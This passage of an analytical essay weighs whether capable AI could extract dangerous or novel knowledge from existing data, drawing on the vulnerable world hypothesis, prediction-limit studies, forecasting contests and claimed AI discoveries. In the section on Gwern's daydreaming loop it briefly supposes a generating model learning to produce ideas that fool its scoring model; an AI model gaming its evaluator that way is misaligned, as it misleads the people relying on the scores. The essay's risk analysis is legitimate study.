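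Other replies pointed out that an image of a falling apple also records shadows, reflections and the bending of light in drops of water. These carry information about optics, which could lead to electromagnetism and from there to relativity. titotal answered that a webcam stores only three colour values for each pixel, and nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from three numbers. A better instrument would weaken this answer, but then much of the gain would come from the instrument rather than from the system's greater capability.

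Some readers argued that a world of pure Newtonian mechanics could not contain apples, grass or people who build cameras, so a system that thought hard about which laws allow such things might arrive at modern physics. titotal had anticipated this argument and used computer graphics for both the apple and the grass in the post, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity. Supporters replied that even a fake image needs someone to make it, so a full explanation must include a world where image-makers can exist. That is true, but a system that only had to predict the next frame would not need a full explanation.

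### Describing the camera and the scene

In Solomonoff's theory, a hypothesis is a program that must output the actual data, in this case the pixels of a video, so it has to describe the camera, the light, the apple and the planet it is falling towards as well as the law of gravity. Two commenters discussed how long these extra descriptions would be, but neither offered a calculation. One argued that they would be much longer than the laws of physics, so the method might prefer strange and more complicated laws that happened to make the scene easier to describe. The other guessed that they would fit into a few megabytes, so a gigabyte of video might be enough to identify the right physics.

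This point favours cruder rules over both Newton and Einstein. It does not favour Newton over Einstein, because both need the same camera and the same apple. For three frames, "move the red patch down, a little further each time" is far shorter than any program containing a planet. But as the data become more varied, a separate crude rule for every falling leaf, swinging gate and orbiting moon soon takes up more space than one law that covers them all, so physics becomes the shorter explanation. A thousand hours of video of different things would therefore be much more useful than a thousand hours of falling apples.

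The commenter who argued the point about simplicity declined to defend the claim about three frames, which is hard to defend as a claim about evidence. Yudkowsky said only that the system would have thought of relativity, not that the footage would favour it. titotal attacked a stronger version, in which the theory gets a fairly high probability, but acknowledged that the passage can be read in other ways.

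There is also little experimental support for the broader view. In a discussion titled *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, LessWrong readers considered a program that had recovered physical laws from measurements. One commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, denied that the program supported his claim and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". Its makers had told the program to look for quantities that stay constant, in a situation where that advice was bound to help.

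A more modest version of the view survives, as the history of Mercury's orbit illustrates. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the orbit was drifting by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Bernhard Riemann had already worked out the geometry that Einstein would later use, but Einstein did not explain the discrepancy until 1915. A better reasoner might well have needed less time, although Einstein also relied on later work in electromagnetism. Meanwhile, astronomers had searched for an unseen planet near the Sun, which was a sensible idea, but they needed telescope observations to learn that it was wrong.

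An advanced AI would start with centuries of measurements like those Le Verrier had, as titotal admits. It could plausibly learn more from them than people have, perhaps much more. But existing measurements would not help it answer some questions, and some outcomes are too chaotic to predict with any amount of reasoning.

### From hidden knowledge to catastrophe

If public records contain many connections that people have missed, some of them may be dangerous. Nick Bostrom has made the most developed argument for how this could lead to catastrophe, though it covers all technology and does not depend on AI.

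Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

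Bostrom's main illustration starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. Banning physics research would have made people wonder why. Sooner or later, some of those who knew would have destroyed cities.

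The danger depends on how easy a weapon is to make and how much damage one use does. Bostrom thinks civilisation might survive if a small nuclear device took five semi-skilled people a year to build. If the same effort could produce something that killed billions at once, a single success would devastate civilisation.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes "recipes for ruin", which are simple, easy to carry out, immensely destructive and almost impossible to govern. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he connects them more directly with AI, arguing that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it gives people and the way it lowers the barriers to dangerous technologies, rather than the chance that the system itself escapes control.

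Together, Yudkowsky's view and Bostrom's give an argument with four premises:

1. A cheap means of mass harm exists that people do not yet know about.
2. A good enough reasoner could infer it from public knowledge.
3. A capable AI system actually finds it.
4. At least one person with access to the finding wants to use it, and does.

Each premise only matters if the ones before it are true, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gave even odds to each of the first three and 90 percent to the last would put the chance that all four are true at about 11 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a person can doubt every premise and still worry about the conclusion. Strong doubt about any one premise is enough to make the conclusion unlikely.

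### Would anyone use it?

The best evidence is for the last premise. Bostrom cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and, in his judgement, would probably have used them. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Even if only one person in ten million belonged to this group, there would be a 63 percent chance of finding at least one member among ten million people with access to a recipe. With a hundred million people, the chance would be over 99.9 percent.

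These figures assume that the rate is fixed and that people with access are typical of everyone else. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the first assumption. He argues that the group grows or shrinks with people's experiences, and that totalitarian regimes and ideologies push many people into it. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is weak evidence for that cause, but he is surely right that the rate can change. The second assumption matters because if only a few hundred carefully chosen people could use the system, the same rate would make a willing attacker among them very unlikely.

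### Could a system infer and find it?

The BioMysteryBench results are partial evidence that a capable system could find what a record contains, and nobody has shown that this ability is close to its limit. But the question writers knew the answers were in the data, and there would be no such guarantee in a search for an unknown technology.

Nielsen stresses that a search guided by understanding can succeed where chance would not. But he also points out that the number of possible materials and devices is exponentially large, and he thinks people will probably never discover many powerful technologies, "no matter how much intelligence" they apply. The system would also find far more worthless candidates than useful ones, as Wren's search did, and an attacker would have to test them.

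Whether public knowledge is enough to infer such a recipe is mostly conjecture. Swanson's fish-oil idea came entirely from published papers, but it still needed a trial. When Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody had discovered fission, and he did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. Experiments on uranium in 1938 pointed to the answer. A better reasoner in 1933 might have listed uranium as a candidate, but would still have needed a measurement to choose it.

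It is harder to say which side the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test supports. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. Bostrom explains that they had wrongly assumed one ingredient would not contribute. Yudkowsky's supporters can take this as proof that brilliant people with every reason to be careful still miss large effects. A sceptic can answer that the designers learned of their mistake from the explosion, not from further thought.

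### Does such a means exist?

The first premise is the most speculative. Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* (2021), a popular version of his argument, takes the same position. Nielsen doubts that anyone could test the hypothesis in the usual way. Discovering a recipe would prove that one exists, but no search could cover all possible future technologies to rule one out.

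The case for taking the premise seriously rests on past surprises. Nielsen mentions William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry and insisted, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would think the idea absurd. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that burned across the planet. The example shows how a world could be vulnerable for a long time without anyone suspecting it. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, however, and the example cannot show that the Earth has an equivalent.

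A common reply is that if ruin were so easy to cause, it would already have happened by accident. Nielsen answers that random events on Earth have produced only an infinitesimal share of the possible arrangements of matter, so the lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence about what a deliberate search would find. This is convincing for complicated recipes, but less so for very simple ones, which random events have had billions of years to produce.

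Others doubt the premise for particular fields or the trend behind it. A commenter on *ASI existential risk reconsidering alignment as a goal*, a discussion of Nielsen's 2025 essay, thinks biotechnology and perhaps nanotechnology are the only physical technologies that could plausibly be a recipe for ruin. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) was sceptical that technology is making the world more open to attacks by individuals and small groups. He was responding to Bostrom's ideas before the journal version appeared.

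The record of past inventions is less reassuring than it looks. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* notes that what Bostrom's hypothesis implies depends on the model of the urn. In the standard model, each draw is independent. Suppose people began with no opinion about how common black balls are, and have made 10,000 draws without one. By the usual rule for such cases, the chance that the next ball is black is only about 1 in 10,000. But the chance of at least one black ball in the next 10,000 draws is about one half, and an AI system doing research might make those draws quickly.

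Ćirković considers the urn a crude model, because inventors do not draw at random. New technologies grow out of neighbouring ones, so he proposes mapping them in advance, identifying the black balls and leaving them in the urn. If he is right, past safe draws are a poor sample of what a different kind of search would find, and neither optimists nor pessimists can learn much from counting them. But a map detailed enough to steer researchers away from a black ball could also lead someone to it.

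## The view that the data and the world set narrow limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that in many fields the limit on what a reasoner can learn from data is only slightly above what trained people already achieve, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it is far above anything people achieve. *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out their view and compares AI to electricity and the internet.

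Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they doubt that most tasks leave much room to improve on human performance. They argue that machines beat people at chess because people are slow, and that few real tasks depend so heavily on speed. Many other tasks, they argue, have a high "irreducible error", which is the error that remains for any predictor because the data do not determine the outcome. They think people are already close to that limit on these tasks.

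The essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting is the more relevant test here because persuasion depends more on influence than on finding connections.

Narayanan and Kapoor also stress that many facts are not recorded anywhere. Much of the knowledge within an organisation is never written down, and learning whether a drug or an economic policy works usually requires trying it on people. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan cited clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, rejects the idea of strict "speed limits" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

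In the same keynote, Narayanan said that language models seem "nowhere close" to the moments of insight in which scientists connect unrelated fields. He acknowledged a few counterexamples, especially in narrow areas such as the mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős. He explained that models do best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody has a clear test for creativity. New training methods might change that, but no training method can remove irreducible error.

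### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known attempt to find out how much of a person's life a computer can predict used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and the children, visited their homes and given them psychological tests. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues opened these data to anyone who wanted to try making predictions, and reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). Narayanan was one of its many co-authors.

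Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9. They also received the results at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict those of the others. There were six outcomes:

- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the household had suffered eviction
- how much material hardship it faced
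- whether the child's main carer had lost a job
- whether that carer had taken part in job training

The organisers received valid predictions from 160 teams and scored them with a version of R²:

R² = 1 − (total squared error of the predictions) / (total squared error from always guessing the average)

A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than guessing the average of the training data for every family, and a score of 1 means they were perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is 89 percent as large as it would be from guessing the average (√0.8 ≈ 0.89).

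Salganik and colleagues compared the teams' predictions with those of a simple statistical model that used only four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, at age 9. The best entries did only slightly better than this model, and many did worse. The teams used different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The teams tended to be wrong about the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes.

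Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, tried to find out why. They began by splitting the expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people whose data are identical. Learning error is the squared difference between the prediction and those people's true average. Both are averaged over everyone. Suppose ten children have identical records, but five later have a grade average of 2.0 and the other five 4.0. The best prediction is 3.0, with a squared error of 1 for every child. No algorithm can do better, because it receives the same input for all ten. An algorithm that predicts 3.5 has an average squared error of 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

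The researchers then interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades were far from the best algorithm's prediction. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a predicted grade of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He usually attended his online school from the dining room, where his parents could watch him, but in the term that the study recorded, he worked from the basement and often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood but dropped out of high school after her father died. No survey at age 9 could have recorded either event. Other errors came from things that researchers could have measured but did not, or measured only coarsely.

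These interviews make it plausible that much of the error was irreducible, but they do not show how much, because surprising results are easy to explain after the fact. The training data also had six times as many variables as families, so some of the shared failure may be learning error that a larger sample would reduce. A system that had learned from millions of other lives might do better, although it still could not foresee the basement.

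Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling an error irreducible without saying which data the predictor has. They suggest that with other data, lives "may be trivial to predict in the future". That is speculation, but they are right that irreducible error must be defined relative to the data, and Lundberg and colleagues also say that changing the data can change it. A record of Charles's computer use during that term would have made the prediction much easier. How far this limit constrains an attacker depends on what data the attacker can collect.

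### Forecasting contests

Forecasting world events is a more direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander looks at contests on Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems forecast the same events. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans came first and second and an AI came third. Alexander judged humans and AI too close to separate. An AI has since won one of the seasonal cups for the first time, according to reports from September 2026, but luck plays a large part in any single contest. To refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, AI would have to win consistently and by a growing margin.

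Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people it certifies as Superforecasters, disputes that AI has caught up. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, it points out that Metaculus's professional forecasters do not have this certification, and says the leading AI companies have not responded to its invitation to a contest. In *Not So Fast*, it says AI systems may mostly copy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices reflect their combined judgement. Forecasts by GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices researchers had given it. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but copying is a serious concern because a system that repeats the market has not found anything new.

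Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, doubts that anyone can forecast much better than people already do. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he recalls that markets did only slightly better than very simple statistical models at predicting American football, baseball and film revenues. He thinks most forecasting is about as hard as predicting next month's weather.

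Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use measures such as salary caps to keep teams evenly matched. He compares Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Prediction markets improved on a naive guess by 0.04 points in Reeves's sports data, while the professionals on Metaculus improved on one by 0.13, so skill matters more on Metaculus.

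Alexander estimates that when a market gives a 50 percent chance to an event that later happens, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54 and 62 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because he based them on rough analogies with past advances, including the progress of chess programs. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters, but even a forecast of 62 percent would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

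A small advantage can still be valuable to someone who can use it thousands of times. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and Alexander thinks speed was part of the reason, since an AI can research and bet on hundreds of markets a week. Narayanan and Kapoor underrate this kind of advantage when they say that speed seldom matters.

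### Chaos

The weather is more than a metaphor here, because physicists can explain why it is hard to predict. It is a chaotic system: it follows definite laws, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, an initial error of e₀ grows after t days to:

e₀ × 2^(t/2)

If the error doubles every two days, an error of a tenth of a degree would reach 3.2 degrees in ten days. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a certain size, measurements ten times better would keep it useful for another 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6, days. Measurements a thousand times better would add about 20 days, and a million times better about 40.

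More intelligence cannot make it possible to forecast the weather on a particular day six weeks from now, because the details that will decide it are too small to appear in today's measurements. A better system could still remove errors that come from the forecasting model rather than the measurements. It could also predict averages, which chaos does not prevent. For example, nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

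Reeves's comparison with world events is looser. No one has measured a doubling time for errors about politics, and some political questions are easy, such as Alexander's example of whether the United States will bomb Canada in the next month. Chaos is a good reason to doubt detailed long-range predictions, but it does not show that human forecasters have already reached the limit.

### Patterns that nobody can compute

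A weather forecaster lacks some of the necessary data, but someone who intercepts an encrypted message may have all the data needed to read it and still be unable to. A typical modern cipher scrambles the message with a 128-bit secret key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If the message is long enough, only the right key will turn it back into readable text, so anyone who tried every key would find the right one. But a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and no publicly known method is much faster.

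Nobody has proved that modern encryption can't be broken quickly. Cryptographers have broken many older ciphers that once seemed secure, and a far more capable AI might break some of today's. For now, good encryption is the clearest example of a pattern that is fully present in the data but that neither people nor machines can find. Attackers often get around encryption by stealing the key or exploiting a flaw in the software around the cipher.

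*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a general way to describe this kind of limit. The two standard measures of information, Shannon's and Kolmogorov's, assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Shannon's is a measure of how unpredictable data are, given their probabilities. Kolmogorov's is the length of the shortest program that prints the data, and is closely related to Solomonoff's theory.

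A pseudorandom number generator shows why that assumption matters. It is a short program that turns a small secret number, called a seed, into billions of digits. By Kolmogorov's measure, the digits contain very little information, because a short program and seed can produce them. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner would eventually identify the program and seed and predict every later digit. An observer with limited time and no access to the seed cannot distinguish a good generator's output from coin tosses.

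The paper therefore distinguishes epiplexity, the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from the data, from time-bounded entropy, the part that such an observer cannot predict. Examples of the latter include pseudorandom generators and chaotic systems. This distinction weakens any argument that a real system could find whatever an ideal reasoner could, because the real system has to treat much of what the ideal reasoner could predict as noise.

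But the distinction also means that what counts as noise depends on the observer, so a system with more computing power may find structure where a person sees only noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* also questions whether the rule that processing data cannot create information holds for observers with limited computing power. The rules of chess, for example, determine the best move in every position, but AlphaZero needed a huge amount of computation to discover moves that grandmasters had missed. Some medical or financial records could also contain patterns that take a lot of computation to find. The paper's practical aim is to help people choose and transform training data, so it does not estimate how much structure human experts are missing.

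### Chance findings and rare targets

A system that searches for patterns in enough places will find some that are not real. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 unrelated variables, which form 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2). If a researcher tests every pair at the 1 percent significance level, which means accepting a correlation that chance alone would produce one time in 100, about 5,000 pairs will pass, all of them false. With 2,000 variables, the number rises to about 20,000.

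Researchers usually test the surviving correlations on new data. About 50 of the 5,000 false ones would pass a second test at the same level, and a third test would probably leave one or none. Researchers can also set a stricter threshold at the start. Accepting only correlations that chance would produce less than once in 50 million tries would keep the risk of any false discovery to about 1 percent, though it would also discard many real but weak relations. A more capable system could rule out implausible pairs in advance, but it could not supply new data on events that have happened only a few times, such as major wars or financial crashes.

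Rare targets cause a different problem, even when the pattern is real. Imagine a test that looks for 1 person in 100,000 and has 99 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity. Sensitivity is another name for recall, while specificity is the share of people without the trait whom the test correctly clears. In a population of 10 million:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 99 | 1 | 100 |
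| Do not have the trait | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

Only 99 of the 100,098 alarms are correct, or about one in a thousand. For half the alarms to be correct, the test would have to clear about 99.999 percent of the people without the trait. If the tests' errors are independent, applying a second test of the same quality to everyone flagged would raise the share of correct alarms to about 9 percent, and a third to about 91 percent. But the errors are often not independent, because the same oddity in a person's record misleads every test.

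False alarms can make a system useless even when it seems accurate in development. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by Epic, a supplier of hospital software, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool had learned partly from the treatment of the condition it was supposed to predict. Better checks might have caught this mistake, but only if someone had thought to look for it.

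### Hidden facts and tolerant attackers

Reeves agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that forecasting has a low ceiling, but unlike them, he expects AI to become vastly better than people at most other things. He compares forecasting to the children's board game Candy Land. The game involves no skill, so an AI's failure to beat people at it would not be evidence about its other abilities.

This matters for misuse because many of the facts an attacker wants are already settled. An anonymous post already has an author, and a program either contains a flaw or does not. The attacker does not have to predict events like the death of Bella's father or Charles's move to the basement, and small errors have no time to grow. Of the sources of irreducible error that Lundberg and colleagues describe, only missing and coarse measurements still apply. These can still protect someone, since a three-word post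 might fit thousands of writers equally well, but more text or better records can remove that protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor effectively concede this point for software. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes. They also note that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Their reassurance about software therefore depends on defenders having the same tools and better access to the systems under test, not on any limit to what machines can find.

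An attacker may also tolerate false alarms that would make a tool useless to a hospital. If one alarm in a thousand is correct, finding it costs about $10 when each check costs a cent, as it might for a suspected software flaw, and about $1 million when each check requires $1,000 of laboratory work. A failed check can also endanger the attacker, because an attempted break-in may alert the target.

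For some attackers, the errors harm other people instead of the attacker. A government looking for 100 dissidents in a population of 10 million could use the test above and arrest everyone it flags. It would catch 99 of the dissidents, along with 99,999 people who were not dissidents.

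## Whether AI discoveries go beyond what people already knew

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why language models, which had memorised so much of human knowledge, had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought a moderately intelligent person with the same memory would notice when separate facts about a symptom added up to a cure, as Swanson did with fish oil. The economist Alex Tabarrok joked that year that the models had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, he later wrote that this was less clear and that Patel had received no good answers.

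Patel's comparison is hard to test, because no person has ever remembered that much. Someone who knew every paper in PubMed would still have to think of the right two together, out of 800 trillion pairs. But his question was fair in 2023, and companies have since announced several discoveries that might answer it. Judging them requires checking for contamination, which means that the answer, or strong hints of it, was already in the model's training data or in what users gave it.

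### Nobody asks the models to look

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen suggests two reasons for the lack of discoveries by language models. The first is that developers freeze a model's parameters after training, so it does not learn from its own work the way a researcher does. Gwern compares this to amnesia and knows of nobody with that kind of amnesia who has produced a major new idea. The second is that a model runs only when someone prompts it, and then it works on whatever the prompt asks for. People's minds wander when they are not busy, and a link between two half-forgotten facts can surface years later.

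Gwern proposes a "day-dreaming loop" to fill this gap:

1. A program picks two facts at random from a large store.
2. A model looks for a link between them that is not obvious.
3. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best results to the store, where later rounds can combine them with other facts.

The last step lets the loop build up ideas from three or more facts without comparing more than two at a time. The loop depends on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce. That is true of puns, but a model cannot tell whether fish oil helps Raynaud's patients by reading a well-written argument that it does. Gwern acknowledges a related danger, that the first model may learn to produce ideas that fool the second, and suggests that someone outside the loop might have to review them.

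The loop would also be expensive, since almost all pairs are worthless. Gwern puts the extra cost at up to 20 times that of ordinary use, based on a guess about how much background thinking people do, but also says that a good system might cost 100 times as much per task. Neither figure is a measurement. If considering one pair takes 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and a million tokens cost a dollar, going through every pair of papers in PubMed would cost about $800 billion. If one pair in a billion were valuable, each find would cost about $1 million on average, not counting the cost of testing it or of dealing with false alarms.

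Few customers would pay for that, so Gwern's explanation is plausible. If models have made few discoveries because nobody pays for the search, then funding one should produce some, especially in a field narrow enough to keep the cost down.

### The step from observation to hypothesis

Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that more searching would not be enough. The argument uses three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Suppose a road floods whenever the river is high. Someone who knows this and hears that the river is high can deduce that the road has flooded. Someone who has often seen the road flood when the river was high can infer the general rule by induction. Someone who finds the road flooded and guesses that the river is high is using abduction, or inference to an explanation. Abduction can also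 mean inventing a new rule to explain something surprising.

Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly getting better at deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that scientific invention needs. Zahavy's case study is general relativity. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on, which is why all bodies fall at the same rate. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and astronomers blamed its one known failure, the drift of Mercury's orbit, on an unseen planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce, and might well have also explained Mercury's drift by adding a planet.

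Einstein instead began with a thought experiment in 1907. A person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and a person in a lift accelerating through empty space would feel something just like gravity. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached this idea by imagining a physical sensation, which a model trained on text cannot do, and suggests that future models will need realistic simulations of the world in which they can run such experiments.

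The paper reports no experiment, and Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions. It might also avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein and Marcel Grossmann in 1913, when they came very close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law in weak gravity. Zahavy also concedes that a model could notice the conflict between a constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time. But a conflict between two accepted theories is a sign that something is wrong even when both make accurate predictions, so a system that looks for contradictions would have had a reason to start searching.

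Zahavy also accepts that the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver must infer a hidden rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap. Leading models now solve nearly all the puzzles in the first version of the test. This leaves Zahavy's narrower claim that models cannot invent the basic principles of a new physical theory because they have never felt anything fall. The evidence for that is mostly Einstein's account of how he thought. Even if Zahavy is right, the limit would affect very few discoveries, since most, including Swanson's, need no new principles.

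### A library that ends in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test. Developers would train a model only on texts up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If the training data contained no later texts, the model could not have learned the theory from it.

A 1911 cutoff is a poor choice for testing Zahavy's argument, however, because Einstein had already published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in a 1907 review article. He then used it in a 1911 paper to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on German physics journals up to 1911 would therefore already have the idea that Zahavy thinks it could not produce. It would still have to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein four more years, but Zahavy thinks a model could mostly manage that part. Testing whether a model could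 produce the idea itself would require training data that ends in 1906.

Keeping later knowledge out would be difficult with either date. A scan of an 1890s textbook may come from a 1930s reprint with a new preface. The person writing the prompt also knows the answer, and could give away Einstein's idea by asking what someone would feel in a falling lift. Judges could agree on a checklist before the test so that the scoring is harder to adjust afterwards. Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein wanted his theory to meet, among them that falling bodies follow the straightest possible paths through curved spacetime and that the energy of gravity is itself a source of gravity. Counting how many of these a model proposed without prompting would be more informative than asking whether it had discovered relativity.

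No model trained on old texts is known to have derived relativity. The existing ones are small by current standards, partly because there is much less text to train them on, so a failure could mean only that the model is weak. One control would be to ask the same model to derive a result that follows from the texts by deduction alone. If it failed at that too, its failure on relativity would not be evidence about abduction.

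### Hypotheses and proofs already in print

A test in early 2025 used an answer that scientists had found but not yet published. Google's AI co-scientist is a system in which several copies of its Gemini model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London gave it a question their group had worked on for years, which was how the same piece of DNA had spread to so many different species of bacteria. This DNA travels inside virus-like particles, each with a head that holds the DNA and a tail that attaches to certain bacteria. The group's experiments had shown that the DNA makes its own heads but picks up tails from various viruses, so it can enter any bacterium those tails fit.

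The co-scientist produced five hypotheses in two days and ranked the researchers' own answer first. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not. But much of the answer was already public. The researchers had given the system a paper they published in 2023, which reported that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The unpublished work added that the pieces of DNA could take tails from a wider range of sources than the group had thought. Penadés later acknowledged that the parts of the answer were already in print in different places.

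The system produced a real explanatory hypothesis, which counts against any broad claim that models cannot do so. It is much weaker evidence that AI can make discoveries beyond human reach, because people had chosen the question, supplied the most relevant paper, and already found the answer through experiments. The system's advantage was that it saved time. Without those experiments, nobody could have told that its first hypothesis was better than the other four.

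In mathematics, it is easier to check whether an answer is correct, but not whether it is new. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website listing more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of those still marked open. Bloom explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published, and the executive withdrew the claim.

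The search was still useful because it found papers that the person who kept the list had missed. Mathematicians could have found them too, given enough time, so the advantage was again in time and effort. For someone who wanted to misuse a model, it might not matter that an answer was already in an old journal, because a forgotten method works as well as a new one. Contamination matters more for predicting what models will find in future, because a system that is very good at finding forgotten papers may be much worse at finding things that nobody has written down.

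GPT-5.2's January 2026 proof for problem 281 on Bloom's list is harder to classify. Mathematicians confirmed that it was correct, but readers then noticed that the result also followed from two older theorems, one from the 1930s. The model's proof took a different route, so the model probably had not copied an existing one. People could have solved the problem decades earlier, but apparently nobody had put the two theorems together. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but it has no similar way to check whether someone has already proved the result or could have done so in a few lines.

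### The enzyme search

The best-documented claim of a new connection in biological data comes from Anthropic. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, states that Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Laboratories use them widely. In bacteria, they often work with a partner protein and pieces of RNA whose genes lie near their own. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of these enzymes. About 950 agents, copies of the model that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, worked for 21 hours.

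Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the agents started with more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, reduced them to about 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote detailed reports on the 20 that looked most promising. They processed about 210 million tokens, or about 1,000 for each of the original enzymes, so they cannot have studied every enzyme and its surroundings closely. They probably relied on ordinary programs for much of the early sorting. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the search would have cost about $2,100. Limiting the search to one family of enzymes avoided most of the expense that Gwern describes.

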